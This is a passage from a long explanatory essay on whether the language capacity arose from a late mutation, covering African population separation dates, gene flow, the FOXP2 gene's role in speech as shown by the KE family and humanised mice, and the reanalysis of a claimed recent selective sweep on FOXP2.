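This figure looks more exact than it is because it combines limits that measure different things. Mallick and colleagues' limits are the times by which 25 and 75 per cent of lines had met, while Bergström and colleagues' are the midpoints for two different pairs of populations. Fan, Kelly and colleagues (2019) report in *African evolutionary history inferred from whole genome sequence data* that the San had largely separated from the ancestors of most other Africans by 160,000 years ago, and from other hunter-gatherers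 by 120,000 to 100,000 years ago. The table includes only the younger range and omits Schlebusch and colleagues' 2017 study.

Adding that study and the 2025 ancient genomes would move the whole-genome median only to about 142,000 years ago, because extreme values have little effect on a median. But when methods err in different directions, the median of their results may not be close to the true date. The choice of 135,000 is at least cautious, since an older separation would mean that the capacity for language is older too.

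### Contact after the separation

The argument fails if a variant could arise in one population and then spread to the other. Bergström and colleagues found that no pair of African populations they examined had separated cleanly, and that the San exchanged genes with the Biaka, forest hunter-gatherers of central Africa, until at least 50,000 years ago.

A little contact between populations can be enough to spread an advantageous genetic variant. In one of Ragsdale and colleagues' models, about 4 in every 100,000 lines of descent crossed between the ancestors of the Nama and those of East Africans in each generation. A population of 10,000 would therefore have received slightly less than one migrant copy of each gene per generation. If carriers of a variant had 3 per cent more offspring, each arriving copy would have had about a 6 per cent chance of becoming established. Once the variant was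 common in East Africa, it would probably have become established in the south within a thousand years, then taken roughly another 15,000 to replace the older form.

Jakobsson and colleagues found much less contact. Everyone in their sample who lived between 10,200 and 1,400 years ago had only southern African ancestry. These people were equally similar to eastern and western Africans, so the researchers think their ancestors probably received no detectable gene flow from either group after 150,000 to 200,000 years ago. But southern ancestry spread north, reaching Malawi by 8,000 years ago, and may have left in earlier pulses from about 70,000 years ago. A new genetic variant would therefore have spread out of southern Africa more easily than into it.

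The seven most complete genomes also lack two variants that protect against malaria and sleeping sickness, although people of West African ancestry had brought both to the region by about 500 years ago. This shows that variants useful elsewhere could fail to reach the south, but language is an imperfect comparison, since protection against a disease is useful only where the disease occurs.

The absence of detectable mixing does not rule out a small amount of it. Tibetans carry a version of the gene *EPAS1* that helps them live at high altitude. Their ancestors acquired it from archaic humans, although very little of Tibetans' other DNA comes from that source. A variant for language could have spread between populations in the same way if its advantage was large.

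Separated populations could also have evolved the capacity for language in parallel. Adult milk digestion arose through different mutations in Africa and Europe, but it only required one enzyme to stay active. Separate mutations seem unlikely to have produced capacities so alike that any child can learn any language. Parallel change is more plausible if selection acted on many old variants that the separated populations had all inherited, but then no single mutation was responsible.

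### Several ancestral populations

The argument also assumes that one ancestral population divided. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* argues instead that *Homo sapiens* evolved in many groups across the continent, citing the varied shapes of early fossils and the long persistence of regional toolmaking traditions. Ragsdale and colleagues' models support a version of this, in which two or more ancestral groups, no more different than living populations are, exchanged people for hundreds of thousands of years. In the best-fitting model, two of these groups merged about 120,000 years ago to form the ancestors of the Khoe-San. Another merger, about 100,000 years ago, produced the ancestors of eastern and western Africans and of everyone outside Africa.

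A history of this kind has no single first split. Ragsdale and colleagues suggest treating 120,000 years ago as the time when the populations they sampled last shared ancestors. Bergström and colleagues argue that single dates can't adequately describe how early populations separated. They think most of today's population structure formed within the past 250,000 years, with small traces of much older divisions.

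Structured ancestry weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a useful variant could have spread through all the groups before the present populations took shape if the groups were in regular contact. But different groups may have contributed different parts of the capacity for language, so it need not have begun in one place. Jakobsson and colleagues propose that many combinations of variants could have made a person "genetically modern". If that is true of language, it is a mistake to ask which population had the decisive mutation.

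### Having the capacity and using it

Huybregts thinks language began as a system for thought and that people started to express it in speech only later. As evidence, he points to click consonants, which are ordinary speech sounds in Khoe-San languages and rare elsewhere. Clicks are weak evidence, since the Hadza of Tanzania also use them, and Jakobsson and colleagues report that researchers have refuted the proposed link between Hadza and the southern African languages.

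Miyagawa and colleagues propose that language triggered the symbolic behaviour that became routine around 100,000 years ago. They attribute the gap after 135,000 years ago to the time language took to reorganise people's lives. But 135,000 years ago is only the latest possible date for the language capacity, so the gap could have been longer. If the ancestors of the Khoe-San separated from other populations 300,000 years ago, the capacity existed at least 200,000 years before symbolic behaviour became routine, and language becomes a poor explanation of the timing.

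They also describe the people whom language transformed as "nonlinguistic", although their brains were ready for language. If nobody was yet using language when the populations separated, each branch must have started using it independently or learned it from the other. The fact that all living populations have language would then show that their common ancestors were ready for it, but not that they spoke. That weaker conclusion still counts against a late mutation, because something people learned, or their circumstances, would have to explain the change in behaviour.

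### What a late mutation would have had to do

If the younger separation dates are right, a mutation before about 120,000 years ago could have reached everyone by ordinary descent, which is compatible with the older part of the period in which Berwick and Chomsky place their mutation. If the older dates are right, the separation is nearly as old as the earliest fossils of the species, so a mutation in almost any part of that period would have needed later gene flow to reach everyone.

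Klein dates the genetic change to 50,000 years ago. By then the ancestors of the Khoe-San had been largely separate for at least tens of thousands of years, and possibly for 300,000. The ancestors of the Mbuti, a people of the central African forest, had also begun to separate from those of West Africans. Other people were leaving Africa or had already left, and some were on their way to Australia. A mutation in one person would have had to reach all these groups and replace the older form of the gene in each, through contacts that brought little other DNA into southern Africa.

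A mutation that made language possible would also have to be present in everyone, including groups that geneticists have seldom sampled. Jakobsson and colleagues examined 106 protein changes that archaic humans lack and that all 208 people in a worldwide sample carry. About 13 of the 106 varied among just seven ancient southern Africans. Those that varied are poor candidates, since people without them presumably spoke.

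Mallick and colleagues looked for the sweep that Klein's hypothesis implies. If a mutation spread through the whole species shortly before 50,000 years ago, almost any two people should have inherited the DNA around it from a common ancestor who lived less than 100,000 years ago. The researchers estimated the age of the common ancestor along the genomes of people from 142 populations. The share of pairs with an ancestor that recent did not exceed 68 per cent anywhere in the genome. They also searched for places where the Khoe-San resemble other living people but all living people differ sharply from archaic humans, and found no strong outliers.

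The search could not cover parts of the genome that are hard to read, and the researchers acknowledge that the second scan could have missed a sweep. But a mutation advantageous enough to cross Africa and reach Australia in 20,000 years should have left a trace in the genome hundreds of thousands of letters long. Mallick and colleagues conclude that one or a few mutations did not drive the change in behaviour. They allow that selection may have acted on many variants that people already carried, but argue that in that case new ways of life caused the genetic change rather than resulting from it.

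## What FOXP2 does

Mallick and colleagues searched the genome for a sweep without knowing what the mutation behind it would have done. With *FOXP2*, geneticists first found out how damage to the gene harms speech, and only then asked whether a change in the gene had helped to create speech. Klein took their discovery as a sign that one mutation could lie behind modern speech, so it matters exactly what goes wrong when the gene fails.

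### The KE family

Researchers discovered FOXP2 by studying a London family known as the KE family. About half of its members, across three generations, had severe difficulty with spoken language. Fisher, who took part in the search for the cause, recounts it in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* (2025). The disorder was about equally common in males and females. Geneticists expect this pattern when damage to one copy of a single gene is enough to cause a disorder and the gene is not on a sex chromosome. The pattern was a surprise because most specialists assumed that such disorders arose from many risk factors acting together.

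In 1998 Fisher and his colleagues traced the gene to one region of chromosome 7. A faulty gene is inherited along with the DNA around it, so they studied 27 family members, looking for DNA markers that relatives with the disorder had inherited and relatives without it had not. According to *FOXP2*, a review of research on the gene, the region was 5.6 centimorgans long, which means that recombination separates its two ends in 5 or 6 of every 100 transmissions from parent to child. A region of that length usually contains dozens of genes.

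An unrelated boy, known as CS, helped the researchers identify the gene. He had much the same symptoms as the KE family, though his parents had none. In his cells, part of chromosome 7 had changed places with part of chromosome 5, and the break on chromosome 7 ran through a previously undescribed gene. Lai, Fisher and colleagues (2001) then found a fault in the same gene in the KE family. One DNA letter had changed from G to A, which put the amino acid histidine in place of arginine at position 553 of the protein. All 15 affected members carried the change in one of their two copies. None of the unaffected relatives had it, nor did a panel of unrelated healthy people. The researchers concluded that children need two working copies of the gene to learn to speak normally.

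Later cases support this conclusion. Fisher reports an analysis of 28 people from 17 other families with damaging *FOXP2* variants, in which 92 per cent had a speech disorder and 84 per cent had a language impairment, while general cognition ranged from average to mild intellectual disability. These percentages may exaggerate the effect, because doctors mostly look for such variants in people who already have trouble speaking.

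### Grammar or mouth movements

Researchers disagreed for years about what was wrong with the KE family. The first published report, by Hurst and colleagues in 1990, described six members and called their condition "a severe form of developmental verbal apraxia", a difficulty in planning the movements of speech. But the six also had problems with language itself, according to *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders*. They had trouble finding words, left off word endings and understood less than other people their age.

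In the same year the linguist Myrna Gopnik proposed that the core problem was grammar. She gave family members tests designed for people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and studied their writing and conversation. She described them as "feature-blind", meaning they could not apply the rules that mark tense, number and agreement, such as adding *-ed* to a verb or *-s* to a noun. If she was right, a fault in one gene could disable grammar while leaving other abilities largely intact. That would fit the idea that one mutation had created grammar.

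Vargha-Khadem, Watkins and colleagues (1995) tested the family more widely and disagreed. Affected members had as much trouble with irregular past tenses, which speakers have to memorise, as with regular ones, so an inability to apply rules could not be the whole problem. They also struggled to copy mouth and face movements unrelated to speech. On average, they scored 18 or 19 points lower than their unaffected relatives on both verbal and nonverbal intelligence.

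Many researchers now think that the problem starts with movement and leads to the trouble with grammar. *Retinoic Acid Signaling*, a review that covers the genetics of speech, describes how this could happen. A child who cannot reliably pronounce a word, aloud or silently, stores a poor record of it. The child then learns vocabulary slowly, does not retain irregular verb forms, and has fewer good examples from which to learn the regular patterns.

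The strongest evidence for this account is that every affected member of the family has difficulty with speech movements, while the other symptoms vary. The difficulty lasts into adulthood and is clearest when people repeat invented words, which they cannot have practised. Low intelligence does not explain it, since several affected members have nonverbal scores in the normal range despite severe speech problems.

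The account has more trouble explaining problems with comprehension. Affected members do worse than their relatives at understanding grammar and at written language, and neither task requires moving the mouth. A poor start in childhood might explain this, or the gene might affect language more directly. Mueller, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences*, note that the family's combination of speech, cognitive and motor problems would exclude some members from studies of the grammatical disorder that Gopnik thought they had. Whichever explanation is right, the family does not have the isolated loss of grammar that would point to a gene for syntax.

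### How the protein works, and where

*FOXP2* codes for a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of other genes. The KE mutation alters the forkhead box, the section of the protein that binds to DNA. Fisher describes cell experiments in which the altered protein bound poorly to its usual DNA targets and failed to regulate them properly.

FOXP2 proteins work in pairs, and the altered protein can still pair with a normal one, so it might also interfere with the normal protein. But people with one copy that makes no working protein have similar symptoms, so having half the normal amount is probably enough to cause them. Nobody has reported a person with damage to both copies. Mice with no working copy die within a few weeks of birth.

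The gene is also active in the lungs, gut and heart, but those organs seem to work adequately with half the usual amount of its protein. In the brain it is active in the deep layers of the cortex, the thalamus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. The striatum receives signals from the cortex and sends signals through other structures to the thalamus, which passes them back to the cortex. These loops help animals learn sequences of movements and eventually perform them without thinking. Speech depends heavily on this ability, because a speaker has to coordinate the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx many times a second.

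Brain scans of the KE family are consistent with this. According to *Impaired Synaptic Plasticity and Motor Learning in Mice with a Point Mutation*, affected members have subtle differences in grey matter in the striatum, the cerebellum and the inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the cortex involved in speech. When they do language tasks silently, the inferior frontal gyrus and part of the striatum are less active than in other people. In the same study, mice with the KE mutation in one copy of the gene developed and moved normally but took longer to learn to run on a tilted wheel.

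Kurt, Fisher and Ehret (2012), in *Foxp2 Mutations Impair Auditory-Motor Association Learning*, trained mice to move in response to sounds to avoid something unpleasant. Mice with either of two mutations found in people with speech disorders took longer to learn. Chabout, Sarkar and colleagues (2016), in *A Foxp2 Mutation Implicated in Human Speech Deficits*, found that adult male mice with the KE mutation ordered the sounds in their calls differently than mice without it.

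Songbirds provide a closer comparison with human speech, because a young bird learns its song by listening to an adult and practising. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* reports that the bird version of the gene appears to be more active in Area X, a part of the striatum used for song, during periods of song learning. When Haesler, Rochefort and colleagues (2007) lowered the gene's activity in Area X of young zebra finches, the birds left out parts of the adult's song and copied the rest inaccurately. The birds had hatched with a normal gene, which suggests that *FOXP2* contributes to learning as well as to building the brain.

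The loops between cortex and striatum may not fully explain how FOXP2 affects vocalization. *Region-specific Foxp2 deletions* proposes that deleting the gene from the cortex, striatum or cerebellum alone does not account for the calling problems of mice that lack it everywhere.

The gene's role in learning may be far older than speech. In *Drosophila FoxP Mutants Are Deficient in Operant Self-Learning*, Mendoza, Colomb and colleagues (2014) altered the fruit fly's only FoxP gene and found that the flies became worse at learning from the results of their own movements. The last common ancestor of flies and people lived more than 500 million years ago. Insects and vertebrates could have evolved this use of the gene independently, but the simpler explanation is that it already played some role in learning movements in that ancestor.

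### Mice with the human version

Experiments with damaged genes show what an animal loses without *FOXP2*, but finding out what people may have gained requires studying the changes in the human lineage. The human protein has 715 amino acids and differs from the mouse protein at only three. Two of these changed after the split from chimpanzees: asparagine replaced threonine at position 303, and serine replaced asparagine at position 325. An early study concluded that selection had favoured these changes within the past 200,000 years. *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues, 2018) used more genomes and could not confirm this.

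In *A Humanized Version of Foxp2 Affects Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits in Mice*, Enard, Gehre and colleagues (2009) put both changes into the mouse's own gene. The chimpanzee protein differs from the mouse protein by a single, similar amino acid, so an ordinary mouse is a reasonable stand-in for the ancestral form. Across almost 300 measurements, the humanised mice were generally healthy. In the striatum, however, their neurons had longer dendrites, the branches that receive signals. These neurons also showed stronger long-term depression, a lasting weakening of the connection between two neurons after a burst of activity, which is one way brains learn. The mice had less dopamine and explored less. Mice with one broken copy of the gene showed opposite effects.

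The researchers also recorded the ultrasonic calls that pups make when away from their mothers. *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders* describes recordings on days 4, 7, 10 and 13 after birth. Humanised pups made as many calls as ordinary pups, and the calls were of the same length and types. The main difference was that the humanised pups' calls were lower in pitch, averaging about 74 kilohertz instead of 77.

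Two later studies narrowed down the effects on the brain. Reimers-Kipping, Hevers and colleagues (2011), in *Humanized Foxp2 specifically affects cortico-basal ganglia circuits*, found longer dendrites in the cortex and thalamus as well as the striatum, but not in the cerebellum. Bornschein, Zeberg and colleagues (2023), in *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions*, made mice with only one of the two changes. The change at position 303 strengthened long-term depression about as much as both changes together, while the change at position 325 had no detectable effect. The samples were small, with eight recordings from mice with the 303 change and three from their ordinary relatives, and twelve from mice with the 325 change and eight from their ordinary relatives. Comparison with other animals also suggests that the change at position 303 matters more. Carnivores and birds have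 serine at position 325, as humans do, but only humans are known to have asparagine at position 303.

Schreiweis, Bornschein and colleagues (2014), in *Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning by enhancing transitions from declarative to procedural performance*, tested whether these differences affect learning. Mice ran to a T-shaped junction and had to turn left or right for food, depending on the texture of the floor. Humanised mice learned the task faster. According to an account by the McGovern Institute at MIT, where some of the researchers worked, a mouse at first solves this task with declarative memory, which stores events and places, and with practice the turn becomes a habit, which depends on procedural memory.

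The researchers then used a cross-shaped maze to test the two kinds of memory separately. Humanised mice did better than ordinary mice only when a task required both. The researchers infer that the human version of the gene speeds up the change from deliberate action to habit. A child's slow attempts at a word also become automatic, but the comparison with speech is speculative, and forming habits faster would help with many skills besides language.

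Experiments on the calls of adult mice have given conflicting results. Hammerschmidt, Schreiweis and colleagues (2015), in *A humanized version of Foxp2 does not affect ultrasonic vocalization*, recorded 68 males, of which 23 had two humanised copies of the gene, 24 had one and 21 had none. Each male met three females in turn, for two minutes each. The researchers expected larger differences than in pups, because adult calls are much more complex. Across 85,635 sounds, they found no significant difference in number, length or order. When they sorted the sounds into six groups, humanised males made slightly larger jumps in pitch in one group, but with so many comparisons this may have been chance. Their methods were sensitive enough to show that males called less, and in longer sounds, with each new female.

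von Merten, Pfeifle and colleagues (2021), in *A humanized version of Foxp2 affects ultrasonic vocalization*, thought the design could have hidden a real difference. Females call too, and a single microphone had recorded each pair together, often with partners that had different versions of the gene. Two minutes is also a short time. They recorded 32 mice, half of them humanised and half of them female, through a whole night. Each mouse had its own compartment and microphone, and could see, hear and smell an unfamiliar mouse of the other sex through openings in the wall.

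Both groups used the same 12 types of sound, but the humanised mice called at a pitch 1 to 3 kilohertz higher, covered a wider range of pitch and used more sounds with sudden jumps. They did not call more often. The researchers discovered that a breeding accident had left some of the humanised mice without *SNCA*, a gene active at the connections between neurons. They recorded another 32 humanised mice, half with the gene and half without, and found no difference between the calls of the two halves.

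These results show at most a small effect. The comparison of sound types pooled all the sounds in each group, and two of the 16 humanised mice produced 39 per cent of their group's sounds, so the result may partly reflect those two animals. The comparison of pitch is more reliable because it allowed for differences between individuals. But the same change lowered the pitch of pups' calls and raised that of adults' calls, which is odd. Von Merten and colleagues reply that the two kinds of call serve different purposes and may be unrelated.

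A larger problem is that mouse calls are mostly innate. Hammerschmidt and colleagues point out that deaf mice develop normal calls, as do mice raised by foster parents of another strain. Even males without most of the cortex sing normally. Mouse calls may therefore reveal little about a gene's role in learned speech, whether or not changing the gene alters the calls.

### Common variants and ordinary ability

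If *FOXP2* set a person's general level of language ability, common variants of the gene ought to explain some of the differences among healthy people. Mueller and colleagues tested 13 common variants spread across the gene in 812 children from Iowa and Illinois, whose abilities ranged from very low to very high. None of the variants predicted the children's scores on spoken-language tests.

One variant appeared to matter in a subgroup of the children, but it had the opposite effect in the rest of the sample and no significant effect in a later check of 308 Australian children. A computer model that considered all 13 variants together also failed to predict language ability.

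The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reasonably common variant that accounted for 2 per cent of the differences among children. Common variants that affect behaviour usually account for much less than that, so those in this gene may still have small effects. Rare damage to the gene does not explain much either, because Mueller and colleagues cite a frequency of about 2 per cent even among children with severe speech apraxia.

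Practically everyone has the two amino acids that changed in the human lineage, so they cannot explain why one child speaks better than another. The null result is therefore not evidence for or against their role in language.

### Why a necessary gene need not be the one that changed

The KE family shows that people need two working copies of *FOXP2* to speak normally. But it does not follow that a change in *FOXP2* gave people speech, as the American Scientist reviewer argued with his example of the television plug. Fisher lists several other genes, including *CHD3* and *SETBP1*, in which damage causes speech or language disorders, and the reasoning that made *FOXP2* famous would make each of them the origin of speech too.

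The KE mutation replaced an amino acid in the forkhead box that people share with chimpanzees and mice. The two changes in the human lineage lie outside the forkhead box, so the mutation did not return affected members of the family to an ape-like version of the gene. It disrupted a part of the protein that is intact in chimpanzees, which do not speak.

To show that a genetic change created an ability, researchers would have to add the change to the ancestral form and see part of the ability appear, or reverse it in people and see the ability suffer. The humanised mice are an attempt at the first test. Their modest results do not prove that the changes were unimportant, because mice lack most of what speech requires. For example, people have direct connections from the motor cortex to the nerve cells that control the larynx, while mice have weak ones at best. A defender of the late-mutation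 hypothesis could argue that *FOXP2* changed last and had a large effect only because everything else was already in place. That is possible, but the mutation would then have completed an ability that many earlier changes had built, and its date would have to be late.

Bornschein and colleagues report that none of the 125,642 people in a database of protein-coding DNA carries the ancestral amino acid at either position, so nobody knows how a person with the ancestral version of *FOXP2* would speak. This absence does not show that the ancestral form would be harmful, since any particular change to a particular DNA letter is so rare that it could easily be missing from a sample of that size.

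## The claim of recent selection on FOXP2 and its reanalysis

The two amino acid changes in the human version of *FOXP2* could have happened at any time in the past 6 million years. The late-mutation hypothesis requires them to have happened in roughly the last 300,000, within the history of *Homo sapiens*. In 2002 geneticists in Leipzig, working with the Oxford group that had discovered the gene, tried to date the changes from the DNA of living people. They estimated a date within the past 200,000 years, which made *FOXP2* the most famous candidate for a late language mutation. Over the next sixteen years, some of the same geneticists and others found that the evidence did not support this estimate.

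### How Tajima's D works

Much of the evidence came from Tajima's D, which compares two measures of how much a stretch of DNA varies. One is π, the average number of differences between two copies of the stretch. The other starts from *S*, the number of sites where at least one copy differs from the rest. Sequencing more copies turns up more variable sites, so geneticists divide *S* by a correction, a₁ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of copies. In a population that mates at random, stays the same size and experiences no selection, π and *S*/a₁ are equal on average. The statistic is the gap between them, scaled by how much that gap usually varies:

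D = (π − *S*/a₁) / (standard deviation of π − *S*/a₁)

Suppose researchers sequence five copies and find 25 variable sites. Dividing 25 by the correction, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 or about 2.08, shows that two copies should differ at about 12 sites. Five copies make ten pairs. If one copy differs from the other four at a site, four of the ten pairs differ, and the site adds 0.4 to π. If the copies split two against three, six pairs differ, and the site adds 0.6. Drift produces, on average, 15 sites with a single odd copy and 10 with a two-three split, so π = 15 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6 = 12, and D is zero. If all 25 sites have a single odd copy, π is only 10. Dividing the gap of −2 by its standard deviation, about 1.6, gives a D of about −1.2.

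A sweep makes D negative because most of the variation left around the favoured variant is from mutations too recent to have spread to many people. These rare variants add to *S* but hardly to π.

Population growth has a similar effect. Two people in a fast-growing population are unlikely to share a recent ancestor, so most lines of descent stay separate back to the time when the population was small. A mutation on one of these lines appears today in one person or a few. But growth affects the whole genome, while a sweep affects only the DNA around one site. A negative D is therefore weak evidence of a sweep until researchers compare it with values from the rest of the genome in the same people.

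### Twenty people and three introns

Enard, Przeworski and colleagues (2002), in *Molecular evolution of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language*, began by comparing the gene across species. Of the 1,880 proteins they could compare between people and rodents, FOXP2 is among the 5 per cent that differ least. Leaving aside some repetitive stretches, only one of its amino acids changed during the 130 million years of evolution that separate mice from the common ancestor of people and chimpanzees. Two more changed in the human lineage in the 5 million years or so since it split from the chimpanzee lineage.

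Relative to silent mutations, which don't change the protein, this is significantly more change than a constant rate would produce. Selection for the new amino acids would explain the excess, but so would a weakening of the selection that normally removes changes to this protein. Enard and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison could not distinguish between these explanations. It also could not show when in those 5 million years the changes happened.

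To find out, they looked for a sweep in living people. They sequenced 14,063 letters from three of the gene's introns, stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. These introns lie just before exon 7, the coding stretch that contains both amino-acid changes. They sampled 20 people: seven from Africa, five from mainland Asia, four from Europe, three from Australia and Papua New Guinea, and one from South America.

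Their 40 copies varied at 47 sites. At 31 of these, a single copy differed from the other 39, whereas drift in a population of constant size would produce about 11 such sites. Two copies differed at about 4 sites on average, compared with the expected 11 or so. Tajima's D was −2.20, and drift in a population of constant size would produce a value this low about twice in a thousand tries.

Enard and colleagues knew that population growth lowers D, and they had two answers. Among 313 other human genes sequenced in a different sample, only one had a lower value. They also calculated Fay and Wu's H, which turns negative when a region has too many derived variants at very high frequency. A sweep can produce this pattern because recombination occasionally moves the favoured variant onto a copy of the chromosome with different neighbouring variants. Those neighbours survive but stay rare, while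 the derived variants from the original copy become very common. Growth does not readily produce this pattern. H was −12.24, a value with about a 4 per cent probability of arising by chance.

The result did not fully fit a simple sweep. A sweep should reduce total variation, but the researchers found no such reduction once they allowed for the region's mutation rate. They suggested that recombination, which seemed to run at about five times the average rate there, had limited the loss of variation. The nearest other gene was 286,000 letters away, too far for selection on it to explain the pattern, so they named the two amino-acid changes as the best candidates for what selection had favoured.

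To date the sweep, the researchers simulated sweeps of different ages to find which fitted the data best. Their best estimate was that the favoured variant reached fixation zero years ago, with a range of up to 120,000 years. Very common variants soon reach fixation by drift, so an excess of them is greatest just after a sweep. Population growth slows drift, so the researchers extended the range by up to 100,000 years and concluded that fixation occurred within the past 200,000 years. They speculated that the human protein improved control of the mouth and face. They added that the date was compatible with a model in which better spoken language drove the expansion of modern humans, and Klein took it as support for his hypothesis.

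### The same protein in Neanderthals

If both amino-acid changes had spread within the past 200,000 years, Neanderthals should have lacked them. Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues tested this in *The Derived FOXP2 Variant of Modern Humans Was Shared with Neandertals* (2007), using bones from El Sidrón, a cave in northern Spain. They had removed the bones under sterile conditions and frozen them at once. After testing 22 bones, they chose two, from different males, in which 98 to 99 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA was of the Neanderthal type.

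Contamination was the main danger, because a trace of an excavator's DNA would also contain the human version of *FOXP2*. The researchers therefore tested other sites where they expected Neanderthals to differ from nearly all living people. All 15 fragments they recovered from the Y chromosome carried the ancestral variant, so modern men can't have contributed much of the DNA. They then recovered one of the two *FOXP2* sites six times and the other three times, and always found the human variant. Laboratories in Barcelona and Lyon got the same result from one of the two individuals. Other researchers later found both changes in Neanderthals from Croatia and in Denisovans.

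Krause and colleagues also looked at seven sites in the neighbouring introns where most living people carry a derived variant. At six, both Neanderthals had only the derived variant, and at the seventh their DNA varied. The Neanderthals therefore had both the protein and the surrounding DNA that seemed to have spread with it.

The researchers considered three explanations. The first was interbreeding, which they thought unlikely because nobody had found evidence of it at the time. The second was that the common ancestors carried both versions and selection favoured the new one only later, in our lineage. But two Neanderthals would be unlikely to have the new version unless it was already fairly common in those ancestors, and selection on a common variant leaves only a faint trace. The researchers preferred the third explanation, that the sweep began before the lineages split, which they estimated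 happened 300,000 to 400,000 years ago.

Krause and colleagues tried to fit the sweep in before the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. They put the end of the sweep as far back as 260,000 years ago and noted that a variant with a 1 per cent advantage takes 50,000 to 80,000 years to spread. The sweep could therefore have begun 340,000 years ago, just inside their range for the split. Geneticists now usually place the split more than 500,000 years ago, so on these dates the sweep would have begun after it. Their second argument has held up better. They argued that dates estimated from living people depend on simplified models of population history and are inherently unreliable.

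Krause told Scientific American's *Cave Speak* that FOXP2 gave no reason to think Neanderthals lacked language like ours. He added that many other genes, still unknown, are involved in language. This second point is more important, because sharing a protein that people need for normal speech does not show that Neanderthals spoke.

Coop, Bullaughey and colleagues (2008), in *The Timing of Selection at the Human FOXP2 Gene*, objected that the variation around the gene looked too recent for an old sweep. The pattern in the introns depends on a few ancestral variants that survive at low frequency. If the sweep had ended before the Neanderthal split, those variants would have had to stay rare without disappearing for more than 300,000 years. By standard theory, in a population of 10,000, a neutral variant on 1 copy in 40 lasts a little over 100,000 years on average before drift removes it.

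They also dated the sweep by counting the mutations that had accumulated in the region, a method that needs fewer assumptions about population size. It suggested that the sweep began as recently as 42,000 years ago, according to Ptak, Enard and colleagues (2009) in *Linkage Disequilibrium Extends Across Putative Selected Sites in FOXP2*. A later paper from the same laboratory gives Coop's date as 55,000 years ago. Both dates are close to Klein's, but the El Sidrón Neanderthals, who lived about 43,000 years ago, already had both amino-acid changes.

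Interbreeding looks more plausible now than it did in 2007, and the DNA that Neanderthals received from relatives of early modern humans could have included a variant that arose in our lineage after the split. But interbreeding would not easily explain the Denisovans, who would also have needed to receive the variant, and it would not support the claim of a sweep that began 42,000 or 55,000 years ago. The simplest reading is that both *FOXP2* amino-acid changes are older than the split. Neither is therefore among the 96 amino-acid changes that all living people share and archaic humans lack.

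### Looking for another target

The sweep could be recent even though the two amino-acid changes are old, if selection had favoured something else nearby. Ptak and colleagues, who included several members of the original team, tested whether the selected site was in exon 7. Recombination on one side of a selected site happens independently of recombination on the other. Someone who carries an unusual set of old variants just before the site, because recombination preserved them during the sweep, should therefore carry ordinary variants just after it.

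Ptak and colleagues tested this starting with one Nigerian, who had supplied 16 of the rare variants in the 2002 sample. Seven of the 16 were ancestral. They sequenced 7,606 letters of DNA on the far side of exon 7 in this person and three others. At five sites there, the Nigerian also carried ancestral variants that the others lacked. They then sequenced part of the region in 14 more Nigerians and found two main versions, one with derived variants on both sides of exon 7 and one with ancestral variants on both sides. Simulated sweeps centred on exon 7 almost never produced this pattern.

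Ptak and colleagues considered gene conversion, in which a short patch of DNA on one chromosome overwrites the matching patch on another, but it could produce the pattern only at high rates confined to the area around exon 7. They thought the data pointed most directly to two separate events. The amino-acid changes would have arisen and reached fixation before the Neanderthal split, and a later sweep in our lineage would have favoured some other variant in or near the gene. They conceded that two rounds of selection on one gene are less likely than one. Given the evidence from 2002, they thought it unlikely that there had been no sweep at all, but they could not rule it out.

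In 2013 Maricic and colleagues, from the same laboratory, proposed a target for the later sweep. The anthropologist Hawks describes the work in *The FoxP2 protein sequence from Neandertals and Denisovans is shared by many*. The team looked for sites in the gene where most of 50 living people carried a derived variant that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. Only one such site, rs114972925, lay in the part of the gene where variation patterns pointed to a sweep. Some sources place it in intron 8 and others in intron 9, but they mean the same site.

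The change affects a regulatory element to which POU3F2, a transcription factor found only in the central nervous system, can bind. In a laboratory line of cancer cells, POU3F2 bound less efficiently to the derived form than to the ancestral form. This made the site a plausible candidate, because a change in the gene's activity in neurons could matter even if the protein stayed the same. But cancer cells are a poor guide to neurons in a growing brain, and the experiment did not show what weaker binding would do there.

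*What is human language, when did it evolve* (2017) goes further than the evidence when it treats the regulatory difference as a sign that language arose after the split from Neanderthals, probably by 150,000 to 200,000 years ago. Hawks had already objected that some living people have the same variant as Neanderthals. Maricic and colleagues themselves reported the ancestral form at a frequency of about 10 per cent in some African populations. At that frequency, about 1 person in 100 carries two ancestral copies. The team proposed studying such people to see whether they differed from others, though nothing in the record suggested that their speech would.

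### The reanalysis of 2018

Researchers had spent years looking for what selection had favoured without rechecking whether the sweep was real. Atkinson and colleagues pointed out that the claim still rested on three introns in 20 people. They repeated the calculation with 53 high-quality genomes from the Human Genome Diversity Panel, a worldwide collection, and a larger set from the 1000 Genomes Project. They calculated D for the whole of *FOXP2*, about 773,000 letters, and for stretches of the same length across the genome. They counted a value as exceptional if it fell in the lowest 5 per cent for the same group of people.

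The mixed sample of 53 genomes was about three-quarters non-African, roughly like the 2002 sample, and it reproduced the signal, with a D for *FOXP2* of −1.305, in the lowest 5 per cent. When the researchers separated the Africans from everyone else, the signal disappeared. D was −0.573 for the Africans and about −0.66 for the others, and neither value was exceptional. The 1000 Genomes data showed the same pattern for the gene as a whole. In the table, an asterisk marks a value in the lowest 5 per cent.

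| Sample and region | Pooled | Africans | Non-Africans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 genomes, genome average | −0.760 | −0.425 | −0.164 |
| 53 genomes, *FOXP2* | −1.305* | −0.573 | −0.657 |
| 53 genomes, the three introns of 2002 | −1.858 | −1.229 | −1.279 |
| 1000 Genomes, genome average | −1.223 | −0.502 | −1.193 |
| 1000 Genomes, *FOXP2* | −1.819* | −1.110 | −1.450 |
| 1000 Genomes, the three introns of 2002 | −2.152 | −1.180 | −2.215* |

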